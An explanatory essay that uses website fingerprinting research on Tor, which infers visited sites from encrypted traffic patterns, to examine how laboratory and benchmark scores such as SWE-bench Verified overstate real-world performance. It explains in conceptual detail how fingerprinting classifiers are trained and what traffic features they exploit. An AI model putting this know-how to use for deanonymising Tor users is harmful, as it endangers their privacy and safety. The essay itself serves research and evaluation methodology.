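# Laboratory accuracy and real-world accuracy: what website fingerprinting on Tor suggests about AI benchmark scores

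## What a traffic classifier does and what its score means

Website fingerprinting means guessing which website a person is visiting from the timing, direction and volume of their encrypted traffic. An observer records the pattern of the traffic, without breaking the encryption, and compares it with the patterns that known sites produce. This is nearly always done using a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Most of the research concerns Tor, a network designed to hide who visits which sites. Classifiers often score above 95 per cent on Tor traffic in the laboratory, but how well they would work against real Tor users has been in dispute for about fifteen years.

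AI systems raise a similar question when a developer reports a high score on a fixed test and a buyer wants to know how the system will do at work. A fingerprinting classifier is an attacker's tool that labels recordings, while most AI systems are products that carry out tasks. The comparison is still useful because traffic researchers have had to measure how much each laboratory simplification raised their scores.

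### What each relay knows

Tor is a network of relays, which are computers run mostly by volunteers. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) gives figures of over 8,500 relays and over 3 million users a day. When someone opens a page in Tor Browser, the Tor software on their machine (the client) sends the request along a circuit, a path through an entry relay (also called a guard), a middle relay and an exit relay. The client encrypts the data in layers, one for each relay. Each relay removes its own layer and can identify only the machine that sent it the data and the machine that receives it next.

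The client connects directly to the entry relay, which reveals the user's internet address to that relay. The data the entry relay passes on is still under two layers of encryption, and the only onward address it can read is the middle relay's. The exit relay needs the destination to look up the site's domain name and open a connection there, but the traffic reaches it from the middle relay and doesn't include the user's address. The website sees only the exit relay's address, as the Tor Project's *Types of relays* explains.

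To break a Tor user's anonymity, someone has to link the user to the site they visit. Fingerprinting attempts this by observing only the user's end of the connection and inferring the site. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) lists who could try it: an eavesdropper on the same local network, the network's administrator, the internet provider, and the operator of the entry relay. All of them can record traffic without delaying or altering it. The vantage point, the place where they record, makes some difference. An internet provider sees a single encrypted connection to the entry relay with all the traffic mixed together, whereas the relay's operator can read a number on each cell that identifies its circuit, and so can separate the traffic of two sites open in different tabs. Clients also keep the same few entry relays for months, as *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting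 in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) points out, so a hostile operator can observe the same user for a long time.

### What the encryption leaves visible

As a precaution against this kind of analysis, Tor cuts traffic into cells, nearly all of the same length (514 bytes in current versions of the protocol, according to Tor Project's *Preliminaries*). Senders must pad any cell they have too little data to fill (Tor Project, *Cells (messages on channels)*). The length of individual packets is therefore almost useless as a clue. Sirinam and Juarez recount that Herrmann and colleagues, the first to try fingerprinting on Tor, relied on packet lengths and identified 3 per cent of visits, and that in 2011 Panchenko and colleagues identified 55 per cent on the same data using other features.

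Those other features come from the way a page loads. The browser requests the page, then requests the style sheet, scripts and perhaps forty images that the page needs, and each comes back at its own size. A request takes one or two outgoing cells, while a 50-kilobyte image takes about a hundred incoming cells. Encryption hides the contents of each cell, but not its timing or direction, or how many cells arrive in a row. Since sites have different images and scripts, they differ in this pattern too.

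Tor could hide the pattern by sending dummy cells and delaying real ones. But Sirinam and Juarez report that several early defences of this kind needed more than 130 per cent extra bandwidth and made pages load two to four times more slowly.

Researchers call the recorded sequence from one visit, or from one circuit, a trace. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, write it as a list of pairs, (t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂) and so on to (t_N, d_N), where t is the time of a packet and d its direction: +1 for away from the user, −1 for towards the user. Here is a very short example that Jansen and colleagues give, with times in seconds from the creation of the circuit:

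```
 0.000015   +1
 0.000463   -1
10.932340   +1
12.070954   -1
13.421017   +1
13.421030   -1
```

The first two cells set up the circuit. Almost eleven seconds later, the client asks the exit to open a connection to a site. The exit confirms about a second after that, and the first data go out and come back. The relay that recorded this example could also read the type of each cell, but someone tapping the line would see little beyond these two columns. The volume is the length of the list, which usually runs to hundreds or thousands of lines for a full page load. Some classifiers don't use the times either. The one that Sirinam and Juarez built uses only the directions of the first 5,000 cells.

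To train such a classifier, the attacker lists sites, visits each one many times through Tor, and stores every trace with the site's name. The classifier adjusts itself until it can identify the site from its trace. Given a stranger's trace, it then outputs the name of a site.

### Closed world, open world and the counts behind a score

The sites on the attacker's list are the monitored sites, and all others are unmonitored. Sirinam and Juarez concede that nearly all studies, including their own, train and test only on sites' home pages, so the tests don't cover someone who follows a link straight to an article.

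In a closed world, every visit is to a monitored site, and the classifier only has to pick which one. Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* describes this setting as assuming a user who opens a small set of censored pages over Tor and does nothing else. In an open world, the visit may also be to an unmonitored site, quite possibly one that was not in the training data, and the classifier must be able to reject it. An open-world experiment still includes only a sample of unmonitored sites. Sirinam and Juarez used 20,000 to represent the rest of the web.

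In a closed world, one number is enough to score a classifier: its accuracy, the share of visits that it labels correctly. Blind guessing among 95 sites would be right about 1 per cent of the time, so a score above 95 per cent means that the classifier has found patterns in the traces that distinguish the sites.

An open world needs more than one number. Take an invented test of 10,000 visits, a tenth of them to monitored sites:

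| | Classifier reports "monitored" | Classifier reports "unmonitored" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a monitored site | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Visit to an unmonitored site | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- Accuracy is (900 + 8,910) / 10,000, or 98.1 per cent.
- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of monitored visits that the classifier identifies: 900 / 1,000, or 90 per cent.
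- The false-positive rate is the share of unmonitored visits that it wrongly reports as monitored: 90 / 9,000, or 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are correct: 900 / 990, or about 91 per cent.

Of these measures, accuracy makes the classifier look best but is the least useful. A program that answered "unmonitored" every time, without looking at any traces, would score 90 per cent on this test but detect no visits to monitored sites.

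Recall and the false-positive rate have to be read together. Most classifiers produce a confidence score, and the tester decides how high it must be to count as a report. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. A recall of 90 per cent is therefore compatible with almost any number of false alarms.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all visits that go to monitored sites, because it is calculated from both rows of the table. If monitored visits became rarer, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would have lower precision, because it would make fewer correct reports relative to false ones. Some authors state the ratio they assumed and call the result r-precision.

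The table leaves out one kind of error. With several monitored sites, the classifier can detect that a visit was to one of them but name the wrong one. Some studies count this as a detection and stricter ones count it as an error, so recall figures from two studies may not be comparable.

### Scripted traces and genuine traces

Every count in that table depends on the tester knowing where each visit went, and nobody can see that at the entry relay. Researchers usually get around this by making the visits themselves. A script drives a browser through Tor to a series of chosen pages and saves the traffic from each visit. Sirinam and Juarez had ten machines on a university campus load the home page of each of 100 popular sites 1,250 times. The result is a scripted trace. The literature calls it "synthetic", which is slightly misleading, because the visitor is artificial but the traffic does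 cross the real Tor network to a real web server. Sirinam and Juarez acknowledge that a more realistic script would imitate how people browse, but they say this is hard to do for Tor because nobody collects statistics on its users, for privacy reasons.

A genuine trace comes from a real user's own activity. Only an exit relay can label one, because only the exit sees the domain name that the client asks it to look up. Tor Browser makes this easier by giving each website its own circuit, so the first name the exit looks up on a circuit serves as the label for everything that follows. This label is less specific than a scripted one because it gives only the domain, not the page.

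Genuine traces are rare in the literature. Jansen and colleagues surveyed 28 datasets published since 2008 and found that all but one earlier study had relied on an automated browser for its labelled traces. In the exception, Cherubin and colleagues deliberately stored none of the genuine traffic, so nobody can rerun their study. Jansen and colleagues then recorded a dataset that others can use. Over 13 weeks in 2023, they logged a random sample of 13.9 million circuits at their eight exit relays, with the domain names scrambled.

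A test can also mix real and scripted visits. Shadbeh and colleagues took their unmonitored visits from real users at an entry relay, without trying to find out where those users went, and produced the monitored visits by script. Cherubin and colleagues trained on genuine traces, but the monitored visits in their test were also scripted. "Tested on real Tor traffic" can therefore mean several things, and neither of these studies showed a classifier picking out real users on their way to monitored sites.

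### Benchmark scores and deployed performance

The AI counterpart of the laboratory score is the benchmark score, which is a system's result on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Deployed performance is how well the system does across the cases, users and conditions of actual use. No single figure measures it, because it depends on who is using the system and for what.

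A third quantity, generalized accuracy, lies between laboratory accuracy and real-world accuracy. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. The two need different error bars, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy may not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. For a traffic classifier, benchmark accuracy is the score on the 95 sites in the test, and generalized accuracy is what the same method would score on other popular sites visited by the same kind of script. Neither is the score on Tor's users. An evaluator can use statistics to estimate generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy because both concern the same kind of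 case. An error bar computed from the benchmark alone cannot account for a change to a different kind of case, such as real users' traffic, however many questions the benchmark has.

AI evaluators recognize that benchmarks have limits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks mainly where time, expertise or money is short, and acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap": test results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. This general statement leaves open when a benchmark score overstates deployed performance, by how much and why. It also leaves open whether website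 fingerprinting research, which has faced the same problem for fifteen years, has found remedies that AI evaluators could use.

Some of the remedies may not work for general-purpose AI. A classifier's label is either right or wrong and can be checked against a known answer, but work done by an AI can be partly right, or correct but useless to the person who asked for it. A fingerprinting classifier also has only one task, while the report defines general-purpose AI by the variety of its tasks, which makes it much harder to say what a representative sample of cases would be.

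Success also means something different for an attack than for a product. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that if certain browsing habits make people easy to identify, the attack is a valid threat, even though one should be careful about extending the result to all users. That seems right for an attack, since the attacker needs only some victims. The same argument would be a poor defence of a product, because buyers expect it to work on their own cases. But evaluators also test what a malicious user could do with an AI system, such as write malicious code, and the attacker's standard fits those tests.

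## How a closed-world score above 95 per cent is produced

Sirinam and Juarez's classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, identified the correct site for 98.3 per cent of visits in a closed world of 95 sites. As in most fingerprinting studies, they chose popular home pages, loaded each one hundreds of times, discarded the failed loads, kept the same number of traces for every site, trained the classifier on some of the traces and reported its accuracy on the rest. Each step has a practical reason, but nearly all of them also remove some of the variety that an attacker would meet in real traffic.

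### From 100 home pages to 95,000 traces

Sirinam and Juarez took their sites from the top of the Alexa list, a ranking of websites by popularity that has since closed. This leaves out inner pages and obscure sites. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2018 measurement of the Tor network in which over 20 per cent of web connections leaving Tor went to hosts outside Alexa's top million.

Each of the ten machines that ran the loading script went through the list five times, loading every site 25 times per round. The rounds spread the visits to each site over time, so that the traces would include different versions of its page and the site would be less likely to ban the machines. This preserved some variety in the websites, but the machines always used the same browser software on the same campus, opened one page at a time and never clicked on anything.

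Scripted visits of this kind also satisfy two assumptions that an attacker would have to check. Wang, Cai and colleagues, in *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (2014), identify them as assumptions behind all earlier work: the attacker knows where the trace of each page load starts and ends, and the user is doing nothing else that could look like a page load, such as downloading a file. They acknowledge that both favour the attacker. Both are automatically true when a script makes one visit at a time and saves each to its own file.

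Sirinam and Juarez then removed traces with fewer than 50 packets or with traffic in only one direction, and dropped every site left with fewer than 1,000 traces, which cut the list from 100 sites to 95. An attacker can't clean a stranger's traffic in the same way, because failed loads are part of that traffic. They may be a large part of it, since half of the genuine circuits that Jansen and colleagues recorded carried 25 cells or fewer. Cells and packets are different units, so the comparison is rough, but a 50-packet minimum would probably have removed much of that traffic.

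An older study shows how much cleaning the data can raise a score. In *Website Fingerprinting in Onion Routing Based Anonymization Networks* (2011), Panchenko, Niessen and colleagues loaded each of the 775 addresses that Herrmann and colleagues had used 20 times. They found that 36.4 per cent of pages had not finished loading within the 90 seconds that Herrmann's procedure allowed. Raising the limit to 600 seconds increased the accuracy of their basic classifier from 11.09 to 30.98 per cent, and new features increased it to 47.36 per cent. Accuracy reached 54.61 per cent after they replaced addresses that only redirected to another page, deleted duplicates, and reloaded any page whose size differed from its average by more than 20 per cent.

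About 27 points of the improvement came from cleaner data and about 16 from better features. Making the changes in another order might have given different proportions, but the cleaning clearly accounted for much of the gain. Panchenko and colleagues defend the longer time limit by arguing that most real users would reload a page that failed. That is reasonable, although the failed attempt still crosses the network before the reload does. Reloading pages of unusual size is harder to defend as realistic, because it reduces the variation that makes a site difficult to recognise.

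With 1,000 traces for each of the 95 sites, every site counts equally towards accuracy. Real visits are concentrated on a few sites, and some sites are harder to recognise than others. Panchenko and colleagues found that their classifier recognised some pages most of the time and others hardly ever. If a classifier is right 60 per cent of the time on one site and 99 per cent of the time on the other 94, its average accuracy across the sites is 98.6 per cent. But if half of all visits go to the difficult site, it is right only 79.5 per cent of the time. Equal weighting can also make a score too low, if the busiest sites are easy to recognise.

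Sirinam and Juarez split the traces 8:1:1, which gives 76,000 for training, 9,500 for choosing the classifier's settings and 9,500 for the test. The error rates on training and test traces differed by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests that the classifier had not simply memorised its training examples. This comparison can't show whether the classifier depends on the campus network, the browser version or the state of the websites during those weeks, because all three parts came from the same crawl.

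### What the classifier learns

Deep Fingerprinting takes each trace as a row of exactly 5,000 cell directions, so Sirinam and Juarez padded shorter traces with zeros and cut off the ends of the 8,121 traces, out of 95,000, that were longer. They had tried lengths between 500 and 7,000, and 5,000 gave the best accuracy.

The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a design from image recognition. Small filters slide along the row, and each responds to a short pattern, perhaps an outgoing cell followed by a run of incoming ones. A pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each stretch, which shortens the row and makes the exact position of a pattern less important. Deep Fingerprinting has four blocks, each with two layers of filters and one pooling step, and the number of filters per layer grows from 32 in the first block to 256 in the last. Later filters work on the output of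 earlier ones, so they can detect longer and more complicated patterns. Two final layers turn the results into a probability for each of the 95 sites, and the classifier chooses the most probable one.

Sirinam and Juarez adapted an image network design to traffic. Image networks commonly use a function that turns every negative number into zero. This would have erased much of the information about incoming cells, which are recorded as negative numbers, so in the first block they used a function that keeps negative values. During training they switched off randomly chosen units to stop the network from relying on a few of them. Thirty passes through the training data took 64 minutes on one graphics card.

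Sirinam and Juarez then ran five earlier classifiers on the same traces, and these scored between 92.3 and 97.3 per cent. Four of the five scored 2 to 4 points higher than in previous reports, which the researchers attribute to the larger training set. Deep Fingerprinting itself reached 90 per cent with only 50 traces per site, and its accuracy mostly levelled off after about 550. Loading the same pages more often can therefore account for a few points of a high closed-world score.

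The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of classifier. CUMUL, a classifier from 2016, scored 97.3 per cent on the traces from the campus machines. Mathews, Holland and colleagues, in *SoK* (2023), report that it scored 76.8 per cent on another dataset. Both figures are for undefended Tor traffic in a closed world, though differences in training may explain some of the gap.

### How the score rose from 3 to 98 per cent

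The best-known closed-world results come from tests of quite different difficulty:

| Study | Pages or sites | Loads of each | Accuracy | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues, 2009 | 775 | about 10 | 2.96% | 0.13% |
| Panchenko and colleagues, 2011 | 775 | 20 | 54.61% | 0.13% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2014 | 100 | 90 | 91% | 1% |
| Sirinam and Juarez, 2018 | 95 | 1,000 | 98.3% | 1.05% |

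The classifiers improved. Herrmann's packet-length method reached only 7.08 per cent even on Panchenko's fully loaded pages. But the later tests also had far fewer pages to tell apart and far more examples of each, so the column of accuracies doesn't measure progress on one task.

By 2014 the closed-world score had also become a poor way to compare classifiers. Wang and colleagues collected 90 loads of each of 100 pages that China, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia blocked. Their classifier scored 91 per cent on these pages and the best earlier one scored 90 per cent, which they describe as no significant difference. In an open world, the new classifier had a recall of 85 per cent and the old one 83 per cent, but their false-positive rates were 0.6 per cent and 6 per cent. That tenfold difference would matter a great deal to an attacker, and the closed-world test did not show it.

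Mathews and colleagues call the closed world "clearly unrealistic in practice" but keep it because it makes attacks and defences easy to compare. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to test classifiers under realistic conditions, but they still test defences in a closed world of 95 websites with about 1,000 traces each.

### Four deficiencies in 28 datasets

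Sirinam and Juarez's choices were typical. The survey by Jansen and colleagues covers 28 datasets from 2008 to 2025 and finds the same four deficiencies throughout:

- The datasets consist of web traffic only.
- They come from simplistic models of the user and unchanging software, and researchers recorded nearly all of them on the user's side of the connection.
- They concentrate on popular pages.
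- The number of traces per site reflects the researchers' plan and has no basis in how often people visit the site.

The restriction to web traffic is probably the least serious of these, since 96 per cent of the genuine circuits that Jansen and colleagues recorded first connected to a web port. The other three affect the web traffic itself.

Several research groups had tried to improve on one point at a time. Herrmann and colleagues took their addresses from the logs of a real proxy server. Juárez and colleagues used the browsing of volunteers, and in 2016 Panchenko's group used addresses that real Tor users had requested. In each case a script then loaded the addresses, so only the choice of pages was realistic. Other datasets include inner pages or several tabs open at once, and one has traces recorded at the entry relay. None of the scripted datasets corrects all four deficiencies.

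Larger datasets have not helped either. The largest scripted one has over two million traces, 2,500 for each of 900 sites, but every trace records a home page loaded in one version of Tor Browser. Researchers also reuse datasets, which spreads their limitations to more studies. The survey lists seven papers that tested attacks on the traces Wang and colleagues collected for their 2014 study.

Jansen and colleagues have an interest in this argument because they offer their own dataset as the remedy, but most of their survey consists of checkable facts about how each dataset was made. "Deficiency" is perhaps too harsh a word for a dataset meant only to compare two classifiers, where fixed conditions are an advantage, but it fits when someone reads the score as an estimate of the danger to Tor users.

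### The same steps in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that became a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. OpenAI built it with the creators of SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark, and explains how in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

Each task begins with an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change, from one of 12 public Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone had already resolved the issue with a code change that came with automatic tests. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the projects' maintainers had accepted all of these changes. Like a list of popular home pages, this source is convenient and has known answers, but it leaves out requests that maintainers turned down, problems that nobody managed to fix, work without tests, other programming languages and all private code.

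OpenAI's screening was much more drastic than anything Sirinam and Juarez did to their traces. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks from the older benchmark. Three people rated each task separately, and the most severe rating counted. They flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks because the description left too much open, and 61.1 per cent because the tests might reject a correct solution. Many tasks had both faults. OpenAI filtered out 68.3 per cent of the tasks and drew the final 500 from the rest.

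After this screening, the score of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 16 to 33.2 per cent. Some of the rise may have come from easier tasks, since about 22 per cent of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9 per cent of the new ones. OpenAI points out that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they would if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

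That is a good defence of half of the screening. A test that rejects correct work is a fault in the benchmark, and removing it makes the score more accurate. But vague requests are an ordinary part of a programmer's job, and more than half of the tasks that OpenAI removed had a description flagged as too vague. Removing those tasks makes the benchmark a fairer test of programming skill, but also makes it less representative of the work programmers do.

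A programmer at work can ask what a vague request means, but an AI system tested on SWE-bench gets only the text of the issue and a copy of the code. One issue in the original set reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words that the developers had agreed on in a later discussion. The system could see neither the discussion nor the test. OpenAI screened out tasks like this. Another remedy would have been to let the system ask questions, but a person or program would then have had to play the user.

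Technical failures lead to further exclusions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that the institute runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. This is similar to discarding failed page loads, and leaving out 16 tasks can't change a score by much.

A language model's score depends heavily on the harness the tester builds around it, which is the software, prompts and tools that let the model read files, edit them and run programs. OpenAI reports that, on a smaller version of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent of tasks with an early harness and 28.3 per cent with a later one. SWE-bench's public ranking accepts harnesses ranging from a simple loop to systems that make several attempts and review them, so a position on it reflects both the model and the harness.

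Every task then counts equally. OpenAI's developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. A system that solved every task of up to an hour and failed the rest would score 91 per cent. An employer whose programmers spend most of their time on longer jobs would learn very little from that score, much as balanced accuracy hides a failure on the one site everybody visits.

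Grading is automatic. The system passes if its change satisfies the tests that the original fix satisfied and breaks none of those that passed before. These tests check only whether the program behaves correctly, while project maintainers who review such changes look at more than that. The tests can also be too strict, even after the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

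This comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks were faulty, but OpenAI's audit was more thorough on the tasks that mattered, with at least six engineers checking each. If no system could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the answers in training.

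The faulty tests complicate the comparison with website fingerprinting. Cleaning the data and keeping conditions constant mostly raise a fingerprinting score. In SWE-bench Verified, some choices raise the score and others lower it, so knowing that a benchmark is artificial isn't enough to tell whether its score is too high.

Questions like these concern what researchers call construct validity: whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined it in a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The review warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research. It calls for better practice and offers a checklist for people who build benchmarks. A review of this kind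 can show that the problem extends well beyond one programming test, but it can't estimate how far any particular score would fall in use. For that, someone has to change the conditions one at a time and measure again, and the steps of the procedure suggest which conditions to change:

| Step | Deep Fingerprinting | SWE-bench Verified | Variety removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the cases | Home pages of popular sites | Resolved issues from 12 public Python projects | Inner pages and obscure sites; rejected requests, unsolved problems, private code |
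| Produce each case | A script loads one page at a time | The system gets a fixed text and a copy of the code | Clicks, other tabs and background traffic; questions and changes of mind |
| Discard the failures | Short traces, and sites with too few traces | Tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests | Failed loads; unclear requests |
| Set the weights | 1,000 traces per site | One point per task | Differences in popularity; differences in length and importance |
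| Separate training from testing | Training and test traces from the same crawl | No controlled separation, since the tasks are public | Changes of network, software and time; unfamiliar problems |
| Prepare the system | Network settings tuned on the same crawl | A harness chosen by the tester | Unfamiliar network conditions; the tools that ordinary users have |
| Score the answers | Share of traces given the right site | Share of tasks that pass all the tests | Differences in the cost of errors; qualities that the tests don't cover |

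## What classifiers scored on genuine Tor traffic

Deep Fingerprinting's 98.3 per cent accuracy was measured on traffic from scripts that loaded home pages. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso published the first scores on traffic from real Tor users in *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), and results in later studies have ranged from failure to nearly the laboratory score. The tests differ in who made the visits, where the researchers recorded them and what the classifier had to identify, so a score means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

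### Real visits at an exit relay

Cherubin and colleagues ran an exit relay and labelled each circuit with the first domain name the client asked the relay to look up. In one week of July 2020 they observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites. Real users made all of these visits, to monitored and unmonitored sites alike, so the traces reflected the pages they visited, their browser versions and their habits, and each site appeared as often as people visited it.

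The researchers used a classifier called Triplet Fingerprinting, which needs few examples of each site. A neural network converts each trace into a list of 64 numbers, so that traces from the same site have similar lists. The classifier keeps the average list for each monitored site and assigns a new trace to the site with the nearest average, or labels it "unmonitored" if even that average is too far away. Updating an average with a new trace requires only the old average and a count, so the researchers could delete each trace within seconds. They had the classifier predict each trace's site before giving it the true label, so they never tested it on a trace it had already trained on.

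The monitored sites came from the 100 that users visited most often through the relay. Accuracy was above 95 per cent when the classifier monitored 5 of these sites, below 80 per cent for 25 and below 60 per cent for all 100. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that an attacker is unlikely to succeed at monitoring more than a few sites.

Even the result for 5 sites is less impressive than it looks, because most of the traffic was unmonitored, which can inflate accuracy. Cherubin and colleagues therefore also report average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. For 5 popular sites, their paper gives the score as 0.82 in the text but 0.67 in the legend of the corresponding graph. With the whole list monitored, the classifier named the right site for over 70 per cent of monitored visits, but only about half of its reports were correct.

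Results also varied greatly from site to site. The classifier missed less than a quarter of the visits to 45 of the popular sites but more than nine tenths of the visits to 6 others.

The classifier did much worse on less popular sites. The researchers ranked 100,000 sites by visits, divided the ranking into blocks of 100 and picked one site at random from each block. Of these 1,000 sites, 307 appeared in the test week. Accuracy was again around 60 per cent, but the classifier got more than three quarters of the visits wrong for 262 of the 307 sites, and average precision barely reached 0.1. A few busy, easily recognised sites had raised the overall accuracy. One of them accounted for more than 15,000 traces, which the researchers suspect came from Tor Browser checking for updates. They could not confirm this because they had scrambled the domain names to protect users.

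An attacker with better equipment could probably have achieved higher accuracy. The researchers' graphics card limited them to 100 traces per site when they trained the neural network, and increasing the number from 25 to 100 had raised accuracy on the popular sites from 30 to 58.5 per cent. They also had to choose a classifier that could learn without stored traffic, and an attacker would not accept that restriction.

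### Training on scripts and testing on people

In April 2021 the same researchers tested whether a classifier trained in the usual way, on scripted visits, would work on real users. They used a script to load 1,000 web addresses ten times each through their relay. The list included news stories, videos and social media posts as well as home pages. They trained one classifier only on these scripted traces, another only on genuine traces from the exit, and a third on the scripted traces first and then on genuine ones.

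All three then classified a week of real traffic, about 1.18 million traces. The task was only to detect whether each visit was to a monitored site, not to identify which one. Only 183 of the 1,074 domains that the script's 1,000 addresses had led to appeared in the relay's traffic that week.

Cherubin and colleagues drew ten random sets of five monitored sites from those with at least 100 visits. On the set that gave the best results, the classifier's average precision was 0.03 when trained on scripted traces and 0.52 when trained on genuine ones. Training on both also gave 0.52, so adding scripted traces did not improve average precision.

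The gap between 0.03 and 0.52 is large, but the scripted classifier had two disadvantages besides the script. It was trained on ten loads of each address, where laboratory studies normally use hundreds, while the other two classifiers went on learning from real visits all week. It had also seen only the pages on the list, whereas real users could open any page on the same domain. The result shows that a small crawl of selected pages was very poor preparation for real traffic, but not how much of the gap was due to the script, too few examples or the wrong pages.

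The choice of sites mattered about as much as the choice of training data. Cherubin and colleagues plot the six sets of sites that scored best after training on genuine traffic, with average precisions of 0.52, 0.42, 0.41, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02. The four sets they don't plot must have scored 0.02 or less. An attacker interested in five particular sites might therefore do fairly well or fail completely, and would have to test those sites to find out.

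### Estimating what an entry relay would see

The operator of an exit relay knows which domain is being visited, so the relay is a good place to collect labels. Attacking there would be pointless because the operator can't see the user. A classifier trained at the exit therefore has to be used on the entry side, where the same visit looks slightly different because the relays in between delay cells and change their order.

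To measure the effect, Cherubin and colleagues ran a closed-world test without real users, in which a script loaded pages through an entry relay and an exit relay that they controlled. Among 5 sites, a classifier trained and tested at the exit identified 91.2 per cent of visits, and one trained at the exit but tested at the entry identified 86.4 per cent. The loss grew with the number of sites. Accuracy was 76.2 per cent at the exit and 65.1 per cent at the entry among 50 sites, and 52.2 and 34.1 per cent among 750.

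Later work on this problem uses GTT23, a dataset of genuine exit traces that Jansen and colleagues recorded in 2023. It contains 13.9 million circuits to 1.14 million domains, and 80 per cent of the domains appear only once. For more than half of the domains with several circuits, the standard deviation of circuit length is greater than the mean. Failed and nearly empty circuits explain some of this variation, but even among circuits with at least 1,000 cells, Jansen and colleagues found more variation within a domain than in two scripted datasets designed to include several pages per site.

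In *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) replayed genuine exit traces in a simulated Tor network to estimate how the traces would have looked at the entry. Shadbeh and colleagues give the study's median F1 score as 0.35. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

That 0.35 is probably a rough figure. Jansen (2026), in *CELLSHIFT*, found that the simulation had left out many of Tor's control cells, which made the replayed traces too short. On scripted visits, where he could check the simulation's output, the replayed traces resembled real entry traces less than the untouched exit traces did. The omission affected both training and test traces, which may have hidden some of its effect on the score.

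Jansen replaced the simulation with a calculation that shifts the time of each cell, and tested classifiers on GTT23 traces converted this way. One of his tests is very close to the laboratory design of Sirinam and Juarez. It uses a closed world of 100 popular sites with 1,000 traces each: 800 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the classifier and 100 for the test. Deep Fingerprinting, which had reached 98.3 per cent on 95 sites in the laboratory, scored 46 per cent when trained on unmodified exit traces. It scored 70 per cent when the training set also contained copies of each trace altered to look as if the same visit had taken other routes through Tor.

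Jansen also ran both kinds of training on scripted visits to 421 sites, with at most 60 original training traces per site. Deep Fingerprinting scored 79 and 90 per cent, much better than on the 100 genuine sites, even though it had four times as many sites to tell apart and far fewer examples. Because the classifier and the training methods were the same, this is the clearest evidence that real visits are harder to classify. Part of the difference must come from the labels, since each scripted label covered a single page, while a genuine label covered every page that people opened on that domain.

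Some classifiers lost far more accuracy. Robust Fingerprinting, trained with the altered copies, scored 73 per cent on the scripted sites and 16 per cent on the genuine ones. The ranking of classifiers also varies between studies. In Jansen's closed world, Deep Fingerprinting beat Var-CNN by 70 to 59 per cent. Deng and colleagues also tested on GTT23, but in an open world with 100 monitored sites, and according to Jansen and colleagues, those results favour Var-CNN.

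Jansen's open-world test is the most realistic of those that use GTT23. He kept only circuits with at least 1,000 cells, which are more likely to be successful page loads. This left about 2.3 million circuits, or one in six. For each of the 200 most visited sites, he trained a separate Deep Fingerprinting classifier to decide whether a visit was to that site. He trained them on one week of traffic and tested them on the following weeks, with every site appearing as often as users had visited it. He then repeated this with a later training week. After he excluded sites with too few test visits, 380 classifiers remained for each training method.

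| Training traces | Median recall | Median precision | Median average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified exit traces | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Exit traces replayed in a simulated network | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Converted traces with altered copies | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

For every 100 visits to its site, a classifier with the two medians in the bottom row would detect 66 and raise about 250 false alarms. Its F1 would be about 0.32. An attacker can reduce the false alarms by requiring the classifier to be more confident before it reports a visit. Jansen calculated the highest precision that each classifier could reach while detecting at least a fifth of the visits, and the median was 0.49. At that precision, about half of the reports would be correct, but the attacker could miss up to four visits in five.

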